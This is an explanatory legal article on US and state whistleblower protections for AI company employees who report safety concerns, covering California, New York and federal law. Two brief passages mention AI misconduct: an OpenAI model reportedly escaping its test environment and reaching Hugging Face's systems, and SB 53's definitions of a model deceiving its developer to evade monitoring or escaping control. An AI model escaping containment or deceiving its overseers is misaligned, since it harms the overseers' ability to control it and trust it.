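# Corporate liability when executives dismiss employees who report AI safety concerns

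## What a retaliation claim is and how a company can be held to account

Whistleblower retaliation law deals with employers who punish workers for reporting wrongdoing or danger. In the AI industry, the worker is usually a researcher or engineer who has told a manager, a regulator or the public that a model is unsafe, and the punishment considered here is dismissal. To win a lawsuit, she needs the court to find that the law protected her report, that the report caused her dismissal, and that the company is liable for its executive's actions.

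In law, retaliation is when an employer dismisses or otherwise harms a worker for making a protected report. A report is protected if its content, its recipient and the person making it all meet the conditions of a whistleblower law. These conditions matter a great deal because employers in the United States ordinarily don't need a reason to dismiss someone.

### Employment at will

Every U.S. state except Montana presumes that employment is "at will", meaning that either side may end the job at any time, for any legal reason or for no reason. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), most other countries allow dismissal only for cause. In California, home to many of the leading AI companies, section 2922 of the Labor Code allows either party to end a job with no fixed term on notice to the other.

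The case of John Guz shows that the at-will rule gives employees little protection against unfair dismissal. Bechtel, an engineering and construction group, had employed Guz for more than 20 years, with steady raises and generally good reviews, when it closed his six-person unit and laid him off. He argued that the stated reason, a fall in workload, was false. The California Supreme Court, in *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc.* (2000), held that long and successful service does not by itself give an employee a right to stay. Guz also could not rely on the duty of good faith implied in every contract, because that duty cannot turn an at-will job into one that requires good cause for dismissal. The court did leave open the narrow possibility that Bechtel's written personnel policies had bound the company to follow certain steps when it chose whom to lay off.

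An at-will employee who proves only that her dismissal was arbitrary has not proved that it was unlawful. If her employer gave a false explanation, that matters mainly as evidence that the real reason was illegal.

Some of the exceptions come from contracts. Senior staff sometimes negotiate a term that allows dismissal only for cause, and union agreements usually contain one. Judges have added other exceptions. The most widely accepted one prohibits dismissals that violate public policy, such as firing someone who refused to commit perjury or who reported fraudulent accounting. Most states that recognise it consider only policies in their constitutions and statutes, according to NCSL, while a minority also accept professional codes of ethics or broader ideas of the public good. An AI researcher who warned of a danger that no statute covers would probably have a better chance in one of those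 minority states.

Statutes also protect some employees from retaliation, but the protection is narrower than USAGov's *Termination guidance for employers* makes it sound. The guidance lists retaliation for reporting "illegal or unsafe workplace practices" among the illegal reasons for dismissal. In an overview now some years old, NCSL counted only about seventeen states with a general whistleblower statute for private-sector employees. Elsewhere, a worker has to find a law that covers what she reported, such as workplace health, pollution or accounting fraud.

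In 1987, Montana began requiring employers to have good cause to dismiss employees who had completed a probationary period. Employers accepted this requirement in return for a cap on damages of four years' lost wages.

### The elements of a claim

An employer may dismiss a worker for almost any reason, so a retaliation claim is about what the employer's reason was. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a federal agency, investigates complaints under 25 whistleblower statutes. OSHA's *Elements of a Whistleblower Complaint* (2025) lists the same four elements for all of them: protected activity, the employer's knowledge of that activity, an adverse action, and a link between the activity and the action. A worker who sues for damages must usually prove a loss as well.

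A retaliation claim starts with a protected report. The worker generally does not have to be right. Under OSHA's manual for investigators, a reasonable, good-faith belief that the employer was breaking the relevant law is normally enough. Complaining to a supervisor or giving information to a government agency can count, though each statute has its own list of protected activities.

Somebody who took part in the decision, or influenced it, must also have known or at least suspected that the worker made the report. Investigators can infer this from circumstances, as when a complaint concerns the only lathe in a plant and only one person operates it, an example from the manual. The manual also allows the inference in small work groups where everyone knows each other, and an AI company's evaluation team may well be that small. A worker who reported anonymously can therefore still have a claim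 if the managers guessed who wrote the report.

An employee who was dismissed can easily show a harmful act. OSHA counts any employer action that could discourage a reasonable employee from making a protected report, including demotion, blacklisting, a transfer to worse work, and conditions so bad that a reasonable person would resign.

Most disputes in retaliation cases are about whether the worker's report caused her dismissal. Statutes differ in how strong the causal link must be. Under some, the report need only have played a part in the decision, while under others the worker must show that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report.

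Finally, California's standard jury instruction for its general whistleblower statute, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 4603. Whistleblower Protection* (2024), requires the worker to prove that she suffered harm and that the employer's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it. For a dismissed employee, the obvious harm is lost pay. She must prove that each element is more likely true than not.

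### Direct and vicarious liability

When the employer is a corporation, its knowledge and reasons have to come from people. A corporation can act only through its employees, agents, directors and officers, and it is responsible for what they do within the scope of their authority. Federal judges in California and eight other western states have a model jury instruction to that effect, the Ninth Circuit's *4.2 Liability of Corporations*.

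A company can be liable in two ways. Direct liability rests on the company's own fault. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability*, a text for law students, gives the example of officers who are careless in setting company policy or in hiring or training staff; the law treats their fault as the company's. Vicarious liability makes an employer responsible for wrongs its staff commit within the scope of their work, even if the company itself was not at fault.

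The scope of employment is wide. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law on agents and employers, says that employees act within it when they do work the employer assigned or follow a course of conduct under the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Many executives' assigned work includes deciding whom to dismiss, so a vice president who dismisses a subordinate out of anger at her safety report is normally still acting within the scope of employment. Showing that the board did not know about the dismissal will rarely help the company.

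The company pays in such a case, and its other officers ordinarily do not. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this rule in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003). A salesman for Triad, a California real-estate company, had allegedly blocked a house sale because the buyers were an interracial couple. The couple sued the salesman and the company, and later sued David Meyer, Triad's president and only shareholder. The Court held that Meyer's power to control the salesman did not make him liable for discrimination he had no part in. Triad was the employer, so vicarious liability fell on Triad. The case concerned a housing statute, but the reasoning applies more widely. When Congress creates a right to sue over a wrong of this kind, the Court presumes that the ordinary rules of vicarious liability apply unless Congress has specified otherwise.

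California's whistleblower statute leads to much the same place for the employer. Its liability can rest on retaliation by "any person acting on behalf of the employer", as the Judicial Council notes in its guidance to judges. The executive's rank makes no difference to that. It can make a large difference elsewhere, which is why four questions have to stay apart:

- Whose act was it? Several people may have had a hand in a dismissal. The final decision-maker is the one whose decision takes effect without needing anyone else's approval.
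- Whose motive counts? The person who signs may know nothing of the report, while the manager who proposed the dismissal was furious about it. OSHA's investigators attribute such a manager's knowledge and motive to the person who acted on the recommendation. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory.
- Who is punished? Punitive damages and criminal penalties go beyond making good the worker's loss, and the law asks more before it imposes them on a company.
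- Who pays? For ordinary damages it is usually the company. An executive pays personally only if some separate rule makes that person liable.

Attribution is the set of rules that determine when a person's act, knowledge or motive counts as the company's own. The phrase "final decision-making authority" appears in the answers to more than one of these questions, but its role is not always the same.

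### Why AI safety warnings fit older law badly

An AI company employee's claim can fail at the first element, before the question of attribution arises. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign very broad promises not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that the company quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake.

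On 4 June 2024 he and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former staff of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems that outsiders do not, and have only weak duties to share it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2024 index in which major AI developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks. Employees can provide this information, but the signatories thought the law protected them too little. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", and that many of the risks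 that worried them were not yet regulated.

That was a largely accurate description of the law in 2024. The California jury instruction has an optional passage telling jurors that the statute does not protect a worker who discloses policies she believes to be "merely unwise". She must have reasonably believed that the policies broke a statute, rule or regulation. A researcher who reports that her company is about to release a dangerous model too early may have disclosed only an unwise policy, and so may not be protected. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* treats this as the most important gap in the California statute, and OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes the same limit in whistleblower law generally.

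*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model used a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the paper, it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had seen the danger beforehand and told a government body.

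The limit exists because a statute or regulation gives a court something to measure the report against. Without one, judges would have to settle ordinary disagreements about how to run a business. A California appeals court raised a related concern in 2009, when it said that protecting internal personnel complaints would draw judges into micromanaging workplaces and create "a legion of undeserving protected 'whistleblowers'". Sayidali and colleagues fairly respond that federal law has for decades protected government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, so courts already have practice in telling serious warnings from minor complaints. Private-sector workers have no equivalent general law, although a bill described in *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) would protect AI staff who report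 substantial dangers as well as legal violations.

The letter asked the companies to promise to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body, and to tolerate open criticism as long as trade secrets were protected. It also asked them to promise not to retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed. Such promises could themselves have some legal force. Under *Guz*, a no-retaliation rule in a company's personnel policies may be a contract term, though an employee would still have to show that both sides understood it that way.

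### A worked example

A fictional AI company in California is preparing to release a new model. Its evaluation lead runs dangerous-capability tests, which measure how much a model would help someone planning a cyberattack, for example. The model fails one test because its answers would help an attacker more than the company's own limit allows. She reports the result in writing to the vice president in charge of the release.

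The vice president wants her gone and recommends her dismissal, giving poor performance as the reason. Human resources reviews her file and raises no objection. The chief executive signs, and the dismissal takes effect the same day. It is unknown whether the chief executive had heard about the failed test.

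## Safety reports protected by California and New York law

The evaluation lead in the example can rely on two whistleblower statutes in California. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in every industry, but only when they report a breach of the law. SB 53, a 2025 act on the most powerful AI models, also covers some warnings about dangers that break no law, but only from certain employees and only when the possible harm is very large. New York has no whistleblower rules written for AI, but its general statute, unlike Section 1102.5, protects warnings about danger to the public in any industry.

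### Reports of lawbreaking under section 1102.5

Section 1102.5 (full text on FindLaw) prohibits an employer from retaliating against an employee for disclosing information if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that it reveals a violation of a statute or regulation. As under the federal statutes, she can be mistaken and still be protected, but a sincere belief is not enough if it is unreasonable.

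The statute protects disclosures to four kinds of recipient:

- a government or law enforcement agency;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation;
- a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry.

Section 1102.5's list of protected recipients does not include journalists, outside researchers or the general public. An employee who only posts her concerns online will generally have no claim under the section, even if the conduct she describes was plainly illegal.

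The statute protects employees even when reporting is part of their job, so a company cannot argue that an evaluator was only doing her work. It also prohibits retaliation against employees who the employer believes have reported a violation or may report one, and against those who refuse to take part in an activity that would break the law. An employer also may not punish a whistleblower's relatives, which matters in the San Francisco Bay Area, where spouses often both work in AI, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

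The section does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secrets. AI companies may well treat test results and training methods as trade secrets, so a company could argue that an employee who sent them to a regulator lost her protection. The argument is much weaker if she sent them to her own manager, who was already allowed to see them.

An employer that breaks the rule may have to reinstate the employee and pay her lost wages, according to a notice from the California Department of Industrial Relations. The employer may also owe her a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, and a court may order it to pay her legal fees.

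### Reports of something the company already knows

Section 1102.5, which California enacted in 1984, originally protected only reports to the government. The legislature added internal reports in 2013, and a dispute at Kolla's, an Orange County nightclub, soon tested how far the new protection extended. In April 2014 a bartender, whom the courts call A.C.R., complained to the owner that he had not paid her for her last three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration authorities.

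In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023), a unanimous California Supreme Court held that an employee can "disclose" a violation to someone who already knows about it. The Court of Appeal had ruled that a worker who told the owner he had not paid her disclosed nothing, because to disclose is to reveal something new and the owner already knew. Justice Liu, writing for the Supreme Court, explained that to disclose can also mean to make something openly known. For example, California requires people who sell a house to "disclose" whether it has an oven or a patio, which any buyer can see. The statute also protects a report to somebody with authority to correct a violation, and a person can correct a violation he already knows about.

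The court was also concerned that the lower court's rule would leave employees unprotected when they confirmed a violation they knew a colleague had already reported. Employers and agencies would then lose corroborating evidence, and the employer could more easily suppress the complaint.

*Kolla's* helps AI safety staff a good deal. Several people usually see the result of an important test, and the executive in charge of a release may see it before the evaluator reports it to him. Under *Kolla's*, the company cannot defend itself by showing that the executive already knew about the result.

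Kolla's took no part in the case, so the court appointed a lawyer to argue for the narrower rule. He warned that a broad one would turn everyday workplace disputes into whistleblower cases. Liu answered that the employee's belief must be objectively reasonable, which excludes disagreements over "discretionary decisions, policy choices, interpersonal dynamics" and similar matters. The ruling therefore did not protect an employee who objects to a model's release only because they think it unwise.

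### Wrongful discharge against public policy

A dismissed employee in California can also sue under the public-policy exception to at-will employment. The oil company Atlantic Richfield dismissed Gordon Tameny after fifteen years. He alleged that it did so because he refused to help fix petrol prices at independent service stations. In *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co.* (1980), the California Supreme Court held that an employer who dismisses a worker for refusing to commit a crime commits a tort, a civil wrong that can bring larger damages than a breach of contract.

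Later decisions extended the tort to whistleblowers but limited it to policies found in a constitution, a statute or a regulation that carries out a statute. The closest to an AI safety case is *Green v. Ralee Engineering Co.* (1998), in which a quality inspector had complained, only to his employer, that it was shipping aircraft parts that had failed inspection. Section 1102.5 did not yet protect internal reports, but the court let him sue in tort because federal aviation safety regulations established the public policy his claim required.

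An AI company that releases a model after a failed safety test is acting much like that parts maker, except that aviation has had detailed safety rules for decades and AI has not. Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, argues in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that the tort already gives AI employees in California "significant rights" without the heavy burdens of SB 53. This seems too optimistic for an employee who warned of a danger that no law addressed. Such an employee may do better now that SB 53 exists, since a court could find the necessary policy in the act itself.

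### What SB 53 adds

The whistleblower provisions of SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, are sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the California Labor Code, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2025). They apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

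Companies seldom publish their computing totals, so outsiders cannot always tell which ones qualify as frontier developers. In January 2026 LawAI counted only two publicly known ones, OpenAI and xAI, though there are probably more by now. Employees of AI companies below the threshold have to rely on section 1102.5 and the tort.

The act's special protection belongs to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

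- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and this causes death, injury or loss of property;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model and somebody dies or suffers injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

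It is unclear how many employees this covers. LawAI notes that anyone working on information security arguably addresses the risk of someone stealing the model weights, so a broad reading could cover a substantial share of a company's staff. A narrow reading might cover only safety team members who work on catastrophic risks. The evaluation lead should qualify under either reading, but a product engineer who discovers a dangerous behaviour by accident may not be covered.

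A covered employee may report that the developer has violated SB 53's safety and transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's model must contribute materially to the harm. The harm must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Property damage does not include a fall in the value of a company's shares.

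The incident must also take one of three forms. The model might give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful federal government activities and risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form.

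SB 53's whistleblower provisions cover more models than its duties to publish and report. Those duties concern frontier models, but section 1107 defines catastrophic risk in terms of any "foundation model", a term with no computing threshold. A covered employee can therefore report a catastrophic danger from one of her company's smaller models, as long as the company is a frontier developer.

The permitted recipients are the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It almost certainly means California's, because the act requires the Attorney General to send the state legislature an annual summary of these reports. The act is less clear about whether "federal authority" includes a member of Congress.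 The list omits California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports.

Section 1102.5 bans rules and policies that prevent protected disclosures, and SB 53 also bans contracts that do so. A frontier developer may not make or enforce a confidentiality agreement that stops a covered employee from taking one of these reports to a permitted recipient. The ban would not cover every part of the agreements that OpenAI used until 2024, because a promise never to criticise the company in public does not in itself prevent a report to the Attorney General.

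Frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights, through a workplace notice or in writing each year. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. If a developer retaliates, the employee can ask a court for a temporary order before trial, and she needs to show only reasonable cause to believe a violation has occurred. The court must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the order. In the lawsuit, once she shows that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation, the company has to prove it would have acted the same way without the report.

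### Any employee may report a breach of SB 53

SB 53's narrow definition of a covered employee matters less when somebody reports a violation. Because SB 53 is a state statute, any employee may report a breach of it under section 1102.5, and the act confirms this in a clause on employees who are not covered. Those employees can also report to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services.

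SB 53 creates many duties that a company might breach. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Large frontier developers, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

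An employee of a large frontier developer who reports that the company ignored its own safety framework is now reporting a violation of state law. Before 2026 these frameworks were voluntary, and such a report usually described only a broken promise. LawAI considers this change the act's main success. It notes that employees now have legal protection for the first time when they correct a company's statements about its safety framework, provided they do so to the authorities.

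### The dispute over the threshold

Luskin calls the standard of 50 people or $1 billion arbitrary, difficult to prove and unprecedented in whistleblower law. She expects companies to fight over each qualifying word, such as "foreseeable" and "material", which would make lawsuits long and expensive. The federal financial fraud laws she compares it to have no minimum amount of harm.

LawAI shares much of this criticism. The definition excludes a danger that would kill 49 people, and one that would kill hundreds in separate incidents. It also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs, however large, although these are one of the dangers that AI companies test for most often. LawAI fears that employees who cannot calculate the likely harm will say nothing.

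An employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger could kill more than 50 people, but she does not have to prove that they would have died. Luskin correctly says that a good-faith belief is not enough, but overstates the burden by writing that a whistleblower must show that the risk is foreseeable and material. A large developer's own framework may help the employee, since it has to define the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If a model has crossed one of them, the company will struggle to argue that her alarm was unreasonable.

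The best defence of the act is its wider protection for reports of violations. An employee who reports that her company skipped a promised test does not have to estimate how many people might die. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, Ganz and Koch welcome every employee's ability to report false statements and other breaches, although they too think the act leaves too much to individuals.

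That defence works only as far as the company's duties extend. Each large developer writes its own framework, and a vague one is hard to breach. Smaller frontier developers don't need one. Ganz and Koch also object that a company need not report the details of a danger from a released model until harm has occurred. Until then, the warning has to come from a covered employee, who must meet the high threshold. The critics therefore seem right about the employee who, before anyone has been hurt, sees a serious danger that her company's framework doesn't address.

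### New York's section 740 and the RAISE Act

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law has no such threshold. The text published by the New York State Senate bars employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing, or threatening to disclose, an activity, policy or practice that she reasonably believes is illegal or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". She can therefore report a danger without identifying any law that her employer has broken. LawAI notes that significant harm to even one person can be enough.

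New York also protects more people than California does, because amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in October 2021 extended its law to former employees and independent contractors (Bloomberg Law, *New York Expands Whistleblower Law to Shield Contractors*, 2021). AI companies often use contractors to find weaknesses in their models by attacking them. California's two statutes generally don't protect independent contractors, though section 1102.5 does bind a company that uses workers supplied by a labour contractor.

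New York law protects reports made to a supervisor or a public body. An employee must sometimes tell the employer before going to a public body, but SHRM's *New York Significantly Expands Whistleblower Law* notes that this requirement now has many exceptions. The law also protects someone who objects to a dangerous or illegal practice or refuses to take part in it.

New York's frontier AI law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, does not directly add to these protections. An early version of the bill included a section for employees who report safety risks, and its sponsor, state assemblyman Alex Bores, had listed "not fire employees that flag risks" among its four aims. The final law omits that section. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* only preserves the rights people have under other laws, and it gives individuals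 no right to sue over breaches of the act.

Accounts differ on when the protections were removed. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, attributes their removal to the amendments that Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that an earlier amendment removed them because Bores's office believed that New York's Labor Law already covered most or all of the same conduct.

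Bores's office was largely right about what an employee may report, since section 740 covers dangers far below SB 53's threshold. The RAISE Act will indirectly widen that coverage. From 1 January 2027, it will require large frontier developers operating in New York to publish and follow a safety framework, much as California does, so workers will be able to report a breach of the framework under section 740 as a violation of law. However, New York's AI workers will not get the anonymous reporting channel that SB 53 requires.

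### Four reports

The evaluation lead in the worked example has a harder case in California than one might expect, because SB 53 treats a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. She reported that a model would give too much help to somebody planning a cyberattack, so a human attacker would be in charge. If the model had instead failed a test on biological weapons, expert-level help could have counted as a catastrophic risk.

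She is better off arguing that the company broke the law. If it is a large frontier developer, and the limit in her test comes from its published framework, a release that ignored the limit could violate SB 53. The company might reply that it had not yet released the model when she wrote to the vice president, so there was no violation to report. The strength of that reply would depend largely on whether the framework required the company to act as soon as the test failed. Her claim would be stronger if she had also refused to approve the release, because section 1102.5 protects a refusal to take part in an activity that *would* break the law. In New York she could argue simply that the planned release posed a substantial and specific danger. Evidence that the model could help attackers shut down a hospital would support that argument better than a test score alone.

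Suppose a large frontier developer promises in its framework to have outside experts test every new model, then releases one without that testing. Any of its California employees who reports this to a manager or the Attorney General has a strong claim to protection, even a lawyer or a marketing assistant with no safety duties. The lawyer would need to be careful, since section 1102.5 does not protect breaches of lawyer-client confidentiality. At a smaller frontier developer, the broken promise is not in itself illegal, so an employee would need reason to believe that the company had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. A New York employee can wait for the RAISE Act to take effect, or show that skipping the test was dangerous.

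A report about a biased chatbot will rarely involve a catastrophic risk, so an employee in California would need to connect it to another law. If the chatbot screens job applicants and marks down older ones, she can reasonably believe that it breaks age discrimination law, and section 1102.5 protects her. A complaint that its answers about politics favour one side is probably only a disagreement about the product. New York law leads to much the same result, because most bias of this kind does not endanger public health or safety.

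Finally, an employee might give her warning to an outside evaluator, a private organisation that tests models for AI companies. The evaluator is neither a government agency nor her superior, and none of the three statutes lists it as a recipient. She may still have a claim under section 1102.5 if the company dismissed her because it believed she would go to the authorities next. In New York, she could try to argue that by talking to the evaluator she was objecting to a dangerous practice, since the clause on objections does not specify a recipient. She would be much safer if she also sent the same warning to her manager.

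An outside evaluator's staff also lack protection if they report safety concerns. According to Ganz and Koch, the legislature removed protections for outside evaluators from SB 53 at the last minute. An AI company can therefore use a confidentiality agreement to stop an evaluator from taking concerns to a regulator, or even to the company's board.

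## Safety reports protected by United States federal law, and the bills before Congress

No general federal statute protects private-sector employees who report danger or wrongdoing. Congress has instead passed separate laws for particular industries and kinds of misconduct. *Compilation of Federal Whistleblower Protection Statutes* (Stophel, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report, collects these laws. None of them is about AI, so an employee with a warning about AI has to connect it to something Congress has already legislated on, such as deceiving investors, breaking the terms of a government contract or violating aircraft safety rules.

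### Fraud at listed companies

Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars listed companies from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a violation of a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, or a violation of a federal law against defrauding shareholders. It covers reports to a federal agency, a member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate.

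The section originally did not mention subsidiaries. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, often because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. In 2010 Congress extended the section to any subsidiary or affiliate whose finances appear in the listed company's consolidated accounts. In 2014 the Supreme Court held in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* that the section also protects employees of a listed company's contractors. A private firm that tests models for a listed AI company may therefore be barred from dismissing a tester for reporting the AI company's fraud.

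SpaceX and Anthropic both listed their shares in 2026, Anthropic on 19 November. Section 806 now protects their employees when they report fraud to a manager. SpaceX bought xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in February 2026, so the section should also protect xAI's staff, as long as SpaceX's consolidated accounts include xAI. OpenAI's staff do not have this protection while the company remains private.

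Even at a company listed on a stock exchange, not every safety warning is a protected report. Suppose Anthropic told its shareholders that it tests whether each model can help someone make biological weapons before releasing it, and an evaluator told her manager that the company had skipped the tests on its latest model. She could reasonably believe that the company was misleading investors about something important to them. If the company instead ran the tests, disclosed the bad results and released the model anyway, she might think the release reckless, but she would have no fraud to report. Listed companies also tend to warn investors about risks in very broad terms, which makes it harder to argue that they hid anything.

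An employee has 180 days after her dismissal to complain to OSHA, which is part of the Labor Department. If the department has not reached a final decision within 180 days of her complaint, she can take the case to a federal court. She must show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal, but the Supreme Court held in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) that she does not have to prove the employer meant to retaliate.

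### Reports to the SEC

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more generous terms to people who report violations of securities law. An employee can sue at once in federal court, usually has six years to do so, and can recover twice her lost pay. However, she must have reported to the SEC before her employer retaliated.

The Supreme Court confirmed that condition in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, said the company had dismissed him for reporting suspected securities violations to senior management. He had not told the SEC, and the Court ruled unanimously against him because the Dodd-Frank Act defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the SEC. Somers could not use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act either, because he had missed its 180-day deadline for filing a complaint.

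The ruling makes timing important for AI staff. An engineer at a listed company who tells only her manager about a false statement to investors can use Sarbanes-Oxley, but must meet its short deadline. If she also writes to the SEC before the company dismisses her, she can use both acts.

Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation also applies at private companies. Private AI companies sell shares to investors, and deceiving those investors is illegal. An OpenAI researcher who reports to the SEC that the company misled investors about its safety testing could therefore have a Dodd-Frank claim, which she would not have if she reported only to the board.

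### A security complaint pleaded as fraud

Attaullah Baig's lawsuit against Meta shows how an employee can present a security concern as fraud on shareholders. Baig says he was head of security at WhatsApp. According to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025), he alleges that 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and that account takeovers affected 100,000 users a day.

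Baig's complaint connects poor security to fraud through what Meta told other people, since poor security is not in itself fraud. In January 2024 he wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that the central security team had falsified reports to cover up decisions not to fix problems. That November he filed a form with the SEC, alleging that Meta had failed to inform investors of material cybersecurity risks. He also alleges that Meta breached a Federal Trade Commission order under which it had paid a $5 billion penalty.

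In December 2024, Baig told Zuckerberg about the SEC filing. Meta dismissed him less than two months later, in February 2025. Meta denies retaliation. A WhatsApp vice president said Baig had been dismissed for poor performance and then went public with "distorted claims". Another spokesperson said he had been a lower-level engineering manager with several directors above him.

Baig sued in federal court in northern California on 8 September 2025, asking for his job back, lost pay and other damages. Meta says the Labor Department had already dismissed his complaint. Baig says more than 180 days had passed without a final decision, which would allow him to go to court. Both statements could be true, since an OSHA dismissal is not final if the employee asks for a hearing. The case had just begun, and no court had decided whether his reports were protected or why Meta fired him.

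The alleged falsification of reports is probably the most useful part of his case, because it concerns deception as well as weak security. An AI evaluator who wants the same protection should say in her report which statement to investors she believes is false. If she describes only the technical danger, the company can argue that she never reported fraud.

### Companies with federal contracts

Two statutes that protect employees of federal contractors and subcontractors come closer to what an AI safety employee needs. Section 4712 of title 41 of the U.S. Code covers most civilian agencies, while section 4701 of title 10 covers the Defense Department and NASA. According to National Law Review (2026), both protect an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is evidence of gross mismanagement or waste, abuse of authority or lawbreaking connected with a contract, or "a substantial and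 specific danger to public health or safety". A report of such a danger is protected even if no law was broken.

Many leading AI developers sell their models to federal agencies, so these statutes may protect many of their employees. The statutes do not expressly require the danger to come from work under the contract, although a company would probably argue that it must. An employee can report to a member of Congress, a congressional committee, an agency's inspector general, or a manager or colleague whose job includes investigating misconduct. A complaint to an ordinary supervisor may not be enough, so the evaluation lead in the worked example would do better to copy her report to the company's compliance office.

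She would generally have three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, and could later ask for a jury trial in federal court. She could win reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees. The statutes do not apply to the intelligence agencies, so they exclude some of the most sensitive uses of AI.

The False Claims Act also protects employees who try to stop fraud against the government. Since 2009 it has covered internal complaints and refusals to take part in the fraud, as The Employment Law Group's *Win More Whistleblower Retaliation Cases* (2026) explains. It would help an engineer who objected that her company was billing an agency for safety tests it had never run, but not if the company had not promised the agency any such tests.

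### Executive Order 14438

On 20 November 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14438, which could make federal contractors more nervous about employees who talk to Congress. It requires contractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately of any congressional request about their work or communications with the executive branch. They must also withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. Agencies are to consider ending the contracts of companies that disobey, or barring them from new ones (Will, 2026, *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*).

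The order does not mention employees and cannot override the two contractor statutes. Agencies must put it into practice, and Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) notes that the White House budget office must write guidance but has no deadline. Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order "blatantly unlawful", according to National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027 and plan close oversight of federal contracts, so the courts may soon have to rule on the order.

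The main legal uncertainty comes from an exception in the contractor statutes. They prohibit a company from retaliating at a government official's request, unless the official gave a mandatory order within his or her authority. No court has decided whether an instruction under Executive Order 14438 could qualify. An instruction to dismiss someone probably would not, since the executive order is about notifying the White House and withholding communications. The case would be harder if an AI company dismissed an engineer for giving a committee emails that the White House had told the company to withhold.

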